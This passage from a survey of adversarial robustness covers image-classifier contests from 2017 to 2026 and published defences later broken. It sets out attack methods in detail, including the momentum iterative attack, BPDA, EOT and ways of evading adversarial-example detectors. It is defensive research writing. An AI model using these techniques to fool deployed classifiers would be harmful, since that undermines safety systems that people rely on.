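The organisers' best baseline shows how much a score can depend on what attackers know. Tramèr and colleagues, including the contest organisers Kurakin and Goodfellow, had trained it on adversarial examples computed on both the network itself and other, fixed networks, a method they call ensemble adversarial training. In the first development round, in August, it came first of 70 defences with 95.3%, coincidentally the same score as the eventual winner's. The team then released the weights, so attackers could compute gradients on it. In the final it averaged 77.3% and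 came 56th, and it scored only 1.9% against one attack. The images were different and the attacks had improved, so the release probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Most of the top defences in the final built on this released model. The second-placed team, iyswim, randomly resized and padded each image and averaged the model's predictions over 30 such versions. This raised the average score from 77.3% to 92.4%. The attackers had the released model but did not know about the random resizing and padding.

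### The winning attack

The attackers' main difficulty was transfer, which meant making images built to fool one network fool others too. FGSM often fails even on the network it uses for its gradients. An iterative attack nearly always fools that network, but it tends to exploit quirks that other networks don't share. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured this with attacks built on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and a related network, Inception v4, on 28.2%. The iterative attack fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images but Inception v4 on only 22.8%.

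TSAIL's attack adds momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss, divides it by its total size and adds it to a running total g. It then moves every pixel according to the sign of the total:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

Here ‖…‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and μ controls how much of the old total carries over. The team used μ = 1, which keeps all of it. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget. The team took ten steps for the non-targeted track.

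Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +3, then −1, then −1. A plain iterative attack raises the pixel once and lowers it twice. The momentum attack follows the running total, which is 3, then 2, then 1, so it raises the pixel all three times. Dong and colleagues found that the momentum attack changed direction less between steps than the plain attack, and they suggest that this keeps the attack from fitting the quirks of one network. With momentum, examples made on Inception v3 still fooled that network every time, and their success rate on Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%.

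The team also attacked several networks at once. It averaged their logits and ran the momentum attack on the result as if it were a single network. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one that the attacker has never seen. In one experiment, the team attacked three networks together and tested the images on Inception v3, which it had left out. The success rate was 87.9%, compared with 72.1% for the same attack without momentum. The success rate was much lower, between 23.3% and 40.3%, when the network left out had been through ensemble adversarial training.

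For the contest, TSAIL averaged eight networks, including the organisers' released baseline defence. The attack won the non-targeted track with an average success rate of 78.2%, while the organisers' FGSM baseline attack scored 34.6%. Its success rate varied widely between defences. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the official results for some of them. The attack succeeded on 93.0% of images against the released baseline, whose weights the team had, but on only 43.2% against the second-placed defence and 43.9% against the third.

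The winning attack had its lowest success rate, 13.6%, against TSAIL's own denoiser, which was the winning defence and kept an accuracy of about 86%. An attack from a lower-ranked team reduced that accuracy to 11.8%, so an attack's average success was a poor guide to whether it would break the best defence.

Targeted attacks transferred poorly. TSAIL won the targeted attack track with a score of 40.2%. The team saw no transfer in its own tests and instead aimed at public models it expected defenders to use. Every targeted attack in the contest scored zero against at least one defence.

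Stronger transfer attacks followed within months. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* added random resizing and padding to each step of the momentum attack, which raised its success rate to 69.8% against the second-placed defence and 20.0% against the denoiser. The original momentum attack is still a common starting point. For example, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) builds on it and uses it for comparison.

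### The winning denoiser

TSAIL's defence is designed to remove the adversarial perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first tried the obvious method of training a second network to make the altered image match the original pixel by pixel. In a test with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this removed more than 60% of the perturbation, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% it had with no defence. The team found that the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it was large enough to change the answer.

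The team therefore changed what the denoiser learns to do. During training, the classifier processes both the original image x and the cleaned image x̂, and the denoiser's loss is the difference between the classifier's responses in a late layer l:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Training updates only the denoiser and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. The denoiser no longer has to restore every pixel, as long as the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it would to the original. Training needs no labels, because the classifier's response to the original image serves as the target.

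The denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks an image to coarse features and then enlarges it, with side connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the adversarial change, and subtracting this estimate from the altered image gives x̂. The team trained it on images altered with FGSM and iterative attacks on several networks. In the same test as before, a denoiser trained on differences in the logits raised accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only half a percentage point.

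The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. The denoiser removed part of the attacker's change and added a pattern of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' logits. The system took about 50 seconds per batch and was the fastest of the top five.

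Liao and colleagues called some of their test attacks white-box, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious attacks" is a better name. Carlini and Wagner had introduced that term for attacks by someone who doesn't know there is a defence. The attackers in these tests had the classifier's weights but computed the adversarial examples as if there were no denoiser. The 69.2% comes from one of these tests.

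Six months after the contest closed, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran the missing test on the code and trained models the team had released. They treated the denoiser and classifier as one long network and ran ordinary PGD on it. They needed no new technique because the denoiser is a normal neural network with no random steps, so gradients pass straight through it. At a budget of 4/255, the smallest in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack could also force any label the attackers chose, with 100% success. Athalye and Carlini add that Uesato and colleagues had also found the denoiser ineffective.

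The two sides disagreed about which attackers matter. Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely against practical systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. Athalye and Carlini replied that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place. They argued that even a black-box attacker may know the type of defence and lack only its exact parameters. They added that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones.

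The contest's own results support Athalye and Carlini. One of the 145 attacks reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 11.8%, although the attack's makers had never seen the denoiser. A real attacker might not know which attack would do this, but could try several. Plain PGD reduced the denoiser's accuracy to zero, whereas four years of white-box attacks on the MNIST challenge network lowered its accuracy by less than two points from the organisers' own PGD result.

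### What independent attackers add

Kurakin and colleagues held a contest because both defences and attacks were hard to evaluate. Testing a defence against several attacks doesn't show that it is strong if the defender chose the attacks beforehand. A new attack may look strong only because its makers implemented the defences badly. In a contest, separate teams build the attacks and defences, and both want to win. The organisers considered this less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to real security conditions than a test run by the defence's own designers.

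The worst-case scores support this. A team that had tested its defence on a few standard attacks would probably have missed the one that defeated it, whereas the contest supplied 145 attacks. The contest also produced a better transfer attack, which researchers later used in their own evaluations.

But the attackers could not see or query the defences. They could study only public models that defenders might reuse, so they wrote general-purpose attacks, and nobody could build an adaptive attack on the denoiser. They also had little reason to concentrate on one defence, since breaking it completely was worth at most 0.95 points. That could still have decided first place in the non-targeted track, where TSAIL led by less than half a point, but a team would have had to guess how the defence worked.

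The organisers concluded that practical systems may be able to reach a "reasonable level of robustness" against black-box attacks. The averages support this only for an attacker who picks a method at random and never adjusts it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) sets out the plan for the next year's contest, which Kurakin also helped organise. Attackers would be able to query the models.

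## Contests with wider rules, 2018 onwards

After 2017, some organisers let attackers learn more about the models. One contest gave them each model's predictions, and another let the submitted attack programs compute gradients. A third contest's organisers planned to publish every defence's code and weights and to accept any image from attackers. VNN-COMP, a separate yearly competition, covers mathematical proofs of robustness as well as attacks.

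### Attackers who can query the model

The Adversarial Vision Challenge ran from July to November 2018. Its organisers included Kurakin, Papernot and Bethge's laboratory in Tübingen, which had built Foolbox. Entrants could build a robust classifier, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. They trained their models on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The organisers collected new photographs for the secret tests.

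For each photograph, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 images it had constructed, and received only the model's chosen label for each. The organisers withheld gradients and confidence scores partly because real systems such as self-driving cars don't reveal them. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a chapter the organisers wrote with the winners after the contest, adds that defenders can easily mask both, so attackers rarely gain much from them.

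There was no perturbation budget. Attacks looked for the smallest L2 change that would fool the model on each image. If S is the set of test images, A₅ the five best attacks and sₐ the altered version of image s that attack a finds for model m, then:

score of model m = median over s in S of ( min over a in A₅ of ‖sₐ − s‖₂ )

For example, if the smallest changes found on five images are 0.2, 0.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 6.0, the model's score is the median, 1.1. A higher score is better. Only the smallest change found on each image counted, so weak attacks could no longer inflate a defence's score, as they had in 2017. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image worst case, though the contest used only five attacks. The organisers chose the median so that a few extreme values could not decide the result, but the score also doesn't show how easily the weakest images can be attacked. In the example,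 the score would still be 1.1 if the first two images failed at a change of 0.01.

An attack's score was the median size of its changes across the test images and the five best models, and a lower score was better. If an attack failed on an image, the organisers counted a plain grey picture as its answer.

Two rules stopped defenders from exploiting the queries. Each classifier had to be stateless, judging every image without using earlier ones. Otherwise it could store the clean photograph and repeat its label for any later image that resembled it. Classifiers also had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. The organisers' proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, gives no reason for this rule but says that random noise inside a model easily defeats most attacks. An attacker who sees only labels has to search for the point where the label changes, and random answers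 make that point hard to find even though the adversarial examples still exist. The random resizing and padding that came second in 2017 would have broken this rule unless the team had fixed the random choices in advance.

Testing every attack on every model would have taken too much computing time. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, it would have required two billion queries. At up to 40 milliseconds each, these could have taken up to 925 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). The organisers ran elimination rounds instead. In the first round, they tested every attack against every model on just ten images, and the better half of each group advanced to a round with 20. They kept halving both groups until ten attacks and ten models remained for a full test. This lowered the maximum to 82 GPU-days, but ten images give only a rough estimate of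 performance, so a good entry could have been eliminated by chance.

The defence track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track had 96 and the targeted attack track had 63. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions.

### TRADES, the winning defence

A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence track with TRADES, a new form of adversarial training. Mądry's version trains the model on altered images with their correct labels. TRADES has a separate term for each of its two aims:

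min over f of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here ℓ is a loss that grows as its two arguments move apart. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x with label y. For the second term, the trainer searches within the budget for the image x′ whose output differs most from the output for x, and penalises that difference. The search does not use the correct label. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy.

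The team arrived at this loss by studying the gap between a model's error rate under attack and its ordinary error rate. The error rate under attack is at least as high, because an attacker can always leave the image alone. The gap comes from images that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. The team derived an upper bound on this gap, and the second term of the loss is meant to shrink the gap by pushing the model's decision boundary away from the training images.

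The inner search is PGD, except that it starts from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The team's final entry summed the logits of three networks trained this way, with half the weight on the largest network.

The best attacks combined transfer with queries. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, used their own models to compute promising directions, then used queries to find how far they had to move the image in each direction before the target model's label changed. Directions from adversarially trained models required much smaller changes to the image than those from ordinary models. The runners-up narrowed their search by drawing coarse patterns of 10 × 10 × 3 numbers and enlarging them, instead of choosing all 12,288 numbers in an image separately.

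After the contest, the organisers tested the three best defences against four gradient-based attacks with full (white-box) access to the models. These defences had clearly beaten the baseline models under the contest's own rules, but the improvement carried over only "to a small extent" to the white-box setting. The submitted attacks made more lasting progress, since with 1,000 queries the winning ones came much closer to white-box results than the organisers' baseline attacks had.

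### Bird or bicycle

In September 2018 researchers at Google Brain announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which let attackers change an image by any amount or submit one that wasn't based on an original. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) invited them to use their own photographs, 3D renderings, collages or the output of image generators. A classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The proposal *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) contains the full rules, most of which correct a specific weakness of earlier tests.

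Small perturbation budgets were the first of these weaknesses. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody rotates the picture, and a real attacker has no reason to stay close to an existing photograph. But if attackers can submit any picture, there may be no original whose label the organisers can reuse, so they planned to have several people judge each submission. An attack would count only if all the judges agreed that the picture obviously showed a bird, or obviously showed a bicycle. This excludes pictures such as a bird riding a bicycle, where neither answer is clearly wrong.

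The task had to suit this procedure. People can tell birds from bicycles in almost any picture, and modern classifiers can do it perfectly on ordinary test photographs, but the task is still too hard to program without machine learning.

A classifier that must always answer has to guess when an input is unlike its training data, whereas a real system could often ask for confirmation. Brown and colleagues therefore let a model abstain on any picture from an attacker. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they required it to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly.

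A single confident mistake would break a defence. In 2017, even an attack that fooled the winning defence on most images barely changed its average score. Attackers would also have the defence's code and weights, so they could design adaptive attacks.

The contest had no closing date, so attackers would also have time. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers offered a reward for breaking it. The other half would fund those rewards, which gave attackers a reason to concentrate on one strong defence. The organisers planned to publish the submitted pictures every week, and a new defence would have to withstand all the earlier pictures before it could enter.

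Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three known attacks. The spatial attack shifts and rotates the picture. SPSA makes small changes to all the pixels under an L∞ limit, and the Boundary attack looks for small L2 changes. Neither of the last two needs the model's gradients. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page reproduces the project's results, which give accuracy when the model answers on 80% of the pictures:

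| Classifier | Date | Unaltered | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A second warm-up task used two classes of handwritten digits. A baseline trained with Mądry's method classified every unaltered digit correctly but scored 0% under the spatial attack. This supports the organisers' argument that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't protect against other changes.

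Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind submitted the entry with the perfect scores. In April 2020 the organisers posted a notice that they were verifying a claim that this entry solved the warm-up, and were preparing to launch the full contest. There is no sign that they launched it. The project's last update was in September 2020, and the April 2020 notice was still on the page when Ecosyste.ms copied it in October 2024.

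The warm-up is a poor substitute for the contest because defenders knew its three attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many entries would be tailored to those attacks and fail against others. Nobody tested the defences with perfect scores in the way the prize required, which was to give attackers the model's weights and 90 days to find one bird that it called a bicycle.

### Ranking attacks instead of defences

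In another large contest, entrants submitted only white-box attacks, and the organisers chose the defended models to be attacked. Tsinghua University's TSAIL group, which had won all three tracks in 2017, organised it with the Chinese company Alibaba for a workshop at CVPR 2021, a computer-vision conference. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that more than 1,600 teams took part.

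The contest had three stages. In the first, each attack ran on 15 published models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. In the second, the best 100 teams attacked 15 other, secret models using the same images. The attack programs could compute gradients on the secret models, but the teams didn't know which models they were and so couldn't adjust their code to each one. In the third, the best 20 teams attacked the same secret models using 10,000 images from each dataset.

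The organisers scored attacks as in the non-targeted track of 2017, by the average share of images that the models got wrong, including those they would have got wrong without an attack. The L∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Attacks could use an average of at most 100 gradient computations and 200 model predictions per image, so the teams competed mainly on efficiency.

The winning attack scored 51.104%, which left the secret models with an average accuracy of 48.9%. Sixth place scored 50.887%, a difference of about 326 of the 150,000 combinations of model and image. Most of the top teams had built on the same earlier method, output diversified initialisation (ODI). Before running PGD, ODI pushes the image in a direction that changes the network's outputs in a random way, rather than starting from a random point near the image, so that repeated attempts explore different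 mistakes. Because the attacks shared this method, they may have missed the same adversarial examples, so their close scores don't show that they found nearly all of them.

The fourth-placed team measured how much each improvement added on the 15 published models:

| Attack | Average share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18% |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76% |
| The same, with a new target class at each restart | 52.09% |
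| The same, with momentum | 52.23% |
| The team's final attack, with its own starting points | 52.40% |

Testing these models with PGD alone would have given an average robust accuracy of 53.8% instead of 47.6%. This six-point overestimate occurred even though all 15 models had been through adversarial training, the type of defence that had held up best. The third-placed team's tests gave a rough idea of where such differences arise. About half of the images were easy to attack, about 40% were almost impossible to attack, and the remaining tenth had adversarial examples that took many steps to find.

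Dong and colleagues wanted stronger attacks because faulty evaluations were holding back research on defences. Attacks are also easier to rank fairly than defences. Each success is an altered image that anyone can check, so an attack can't score well by accident, the way a defence can when nobody enters the right attack.

The organisers used only adversarially trained models, partly because such models give the same answer every time and have usable gradients. They also asked for general attacks that would work on any of the models. The contest produced a better standard attack for defences of this kind, but entrants got no practice on defences that hide or distort their gradients, which are the hardest to evaluate.

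### A contest for proofs

Even the best attack in the CVPR contest gave only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Every year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers, which can also give a lower bound. Entrants write these programs to try to prove that a network has a stated property. The networks and properties became larger and more complex in each of the first three years, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

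Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property may be that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the label of a certain photograph. Other problems concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and malware detection. The scoring is simple:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly reports that the property holds | 10 |
| Reports a violation and supplies a valid counterexample | 10 |
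| Gives a wrong answer | −150 |
| Gives no answer, crashes or runs out of time | 0 |

For an image classifier, a counterexample is an adversarial example. One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so guessing gains points only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points for each set of related problems so that the best tool gets 100, then add each tool's scores across the sets.

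The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. From 2026, the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser one. A counterexample whose output misses the required value by at most 0.0001 still earns ten points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

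The organisers can check counterexamples but have no comparable check for proofs. The right answer to most problems is unknown, so a tool that reports a proof gets its ten points unless a rival produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported that the property held on each of 200 problems with vision transformers, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who set the vision transformer problems had removed nearly all the cases in which PGD found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers.

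Some problem sets address this by building in known answers. The SAT ReLU set contains networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to write out their proofs, which a separate program could check.

### How a verifier decides

The most successful tools use a method called branch and bound. They first calculate limits on the network's outputs, much as interval bound propagation does, but with formulas that give tighter limits. If the limits are still too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem. Most of the networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The tools pick a unit whose input could be positive or negative and handle the two cases separately. The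 unit is linear within each case, so the limits become tighter.

Suppose the first calculation shows that the correct class scores between 0.5 points below and 2 points above the highest-scoring other class. This is inconclusive, because the model might still choose the wrong class. After one split, the difference might lie between 0.1 and 2 in the first case and between 0.2 and 1.4 in the second. It is positive in both, so the image is robust. If one case remains undecided, the tool splits it again. Thirty undecided units can produce about a billion cases, which is why verifiers often run out of time.

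Thirteen tools entered in 2026. These are some of the results from the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

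The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came a close second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of the contest's organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The penalty for wrong or unsupported answers is severe. On one set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, NeuralSAT solved 963 but gave 86 such answers, which left it with a total of −3,270 points and a score of zero for that set.

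SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD first and then tries to prove the property without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so on these problems attacking was much easier than proving. The exception was SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple's PGD attack found none.

### What a proof settles, and for which networks

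Proofs set a limit on how far later attacks can lower a model's robust accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images for six networks. These are four of them, all seven-layer convolutional networks that he had trained to be easier to verify:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
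|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

In the third row, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, because only the robustness of the undecided images is unknown. If the verifier is sound, no later attack can push it below 35.49%, a guarantee that attacks alone can't provide. For the wide network at 2/255, the possible range is much larger, from 60.28% to 74.61%. The network with the guarantee at 8/255 also has low clean accuracy, misclassifying more than two in five unaltered images.

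The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these let the attacker change only a single pixel, and robust accuracy can't be calculated from 18 selected problems. Results on networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters better show what is practical. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 177 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet. The designers had already removed the images whose robustness a simple method could prove.

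Small networks can also be hard to verify. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and the α,β-CROWN team had cut down their layers to make them manageable. Even with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the team's tool left 77 of the 200 problems undecided.

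## Published defences that failed under new attacks, 2017 to 2020

Most defences never entered a competition, so readers had to rely mainly on the scores that the designers published from their own tests. From 2017, a small group of researchers designed new attacks against other people's published defences. They usually found much lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and these re-evaluations became the field's main test of whether a defence worked.

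### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They rebuilt seven of the ten because the designers had not released their code.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, each against up to three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows everything about it, including its weights, and the third knows how the designers trained it but has to train a copy on different data. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. For example, one that monitors the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples made with FGSM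 or another simple attack. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier at once. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where the loss ℓ falls as the attack gets closer to success, and the constant c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. To attack both networks together, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector's output D is positive when it flags an image, then:

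score of class N+1 = (D + 1) · max over i ≤ N of Zᵢ

Suppose the highest logit is 10. If the detector's output D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15, the highest score, and the image is rejected. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores only 7 and the image is assigned to the ordinary class. Any image that the combined network puts in the wrong ordinary class is therefore both misclassified and undetected. One detector caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. The attack on the combined network evaded it every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

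The same method nearly failed against a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. The detector runs the network many times and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the combined attack's images, and a less persistent evaluator might have reported that the defence partly worked. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector measured variation in probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no value of c gave a useful balance. They switched to a different loss, averaged over several copies of the network with different units switched off. An image that fools every copy tends to get the same wrong label on every run, so its predictions vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as usual, though they were still invisible, and Carlini and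 Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

Other detectors relied on quirks of MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels at the edge are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. One detector picked up this difference, but it found none on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who knew about the detector could avoid brightening the edge pixels.

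When the attacker knew everything, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the name they gave to gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. They broke six of these completely and one partly:

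| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
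| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The attack on cascade adversarial training used an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the 0.031 (roughly 8/255) used for the other CIFAR-10 defences. The last two defences in the table are forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed.

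**Shattered gradients** are gradients that are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, this step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It uses the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the awkward step with a similar, smooth function in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Many defences clean the image with some step g before giving it to the classifier f, and g(x) stays close to x. The attacker can then pretend in the backward pass that g does nothing:

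gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

For example, if a defence rounds pixels to the nearest tenth, a pixel of 0.63 reaches the classifier as 0.6. If the classifier's gradient at 0.6 shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker raises the 0.63 in small steps. The classifier's input stays the same until the pixel passes 0.65 and rounds to 0.7. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass, because replacing it with a smooth approximation in both passes made the attack much weaker or useless.

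Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Adding the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices whenever they classify an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be of little use for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random choices at each step. If t₁ to tₙ are n random transformations of the image, then:

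gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

One of the nine defences used random resizing and padding, the idea behind the second-placed defence in the 2017 NIPS contest. Its designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8%. They called an attack over more patterns "computationally impossible". EOT used only a sample of the patterns at each step and lowered accuracy to 0%, even when the model had to be wrong ten times out of ten for an attack to count as successful.

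Attacks can also combine BPDA and EOT. Some of the input transformations in the table delete random pixels and then fill in the gaps, which is both random and impossible to differentiate. An attack can use EOT to average over the random deletions and BPDA to approximate the gradient of the filling step.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying the image. The backward pass multiplies a factor from every step, and the product can become too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003, while a factor of 1.1 grows to almost 14,000.

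Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. For each input, the defence runs a loop to find the z whose picture is closest to that input, then classifies the picture instead. An attacker can get around the loop by searching over z instead of over pixels, a method called reparameterisation. Any picture that G can produce should pass through the defence unchanged, so the attacker can skip the loop and compute the gradient through G just once.

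This attack would have reduced a perfect version of Defense-GAN to 0% accuracy. The real defence searches imperfectly and shifts the pictures slightly, so the attack failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA instead, which lowered accuracy from the claimed 96% to 55%, and Carlini later posed lowering it further as an open challenge. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues lowered it to 3% at the same budget by searching over z while averaging over random noise added to the picture. The 55% had been only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack, even though experts in attacking defences had produced it.

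### Warning signs, and a mistake by the attackers

Some of the original evaluations had already shown signs of obfuscated gradients. The accuracy of thermometer encoding was 67% under a transfer attack and 80% under the designers' white-box attack, although a working white-box attack would have reduced it at least as much as the transfer attack did. In Defense-GAN's original evaluation, an attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, when it should have succeeded almost every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists two other signs: a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

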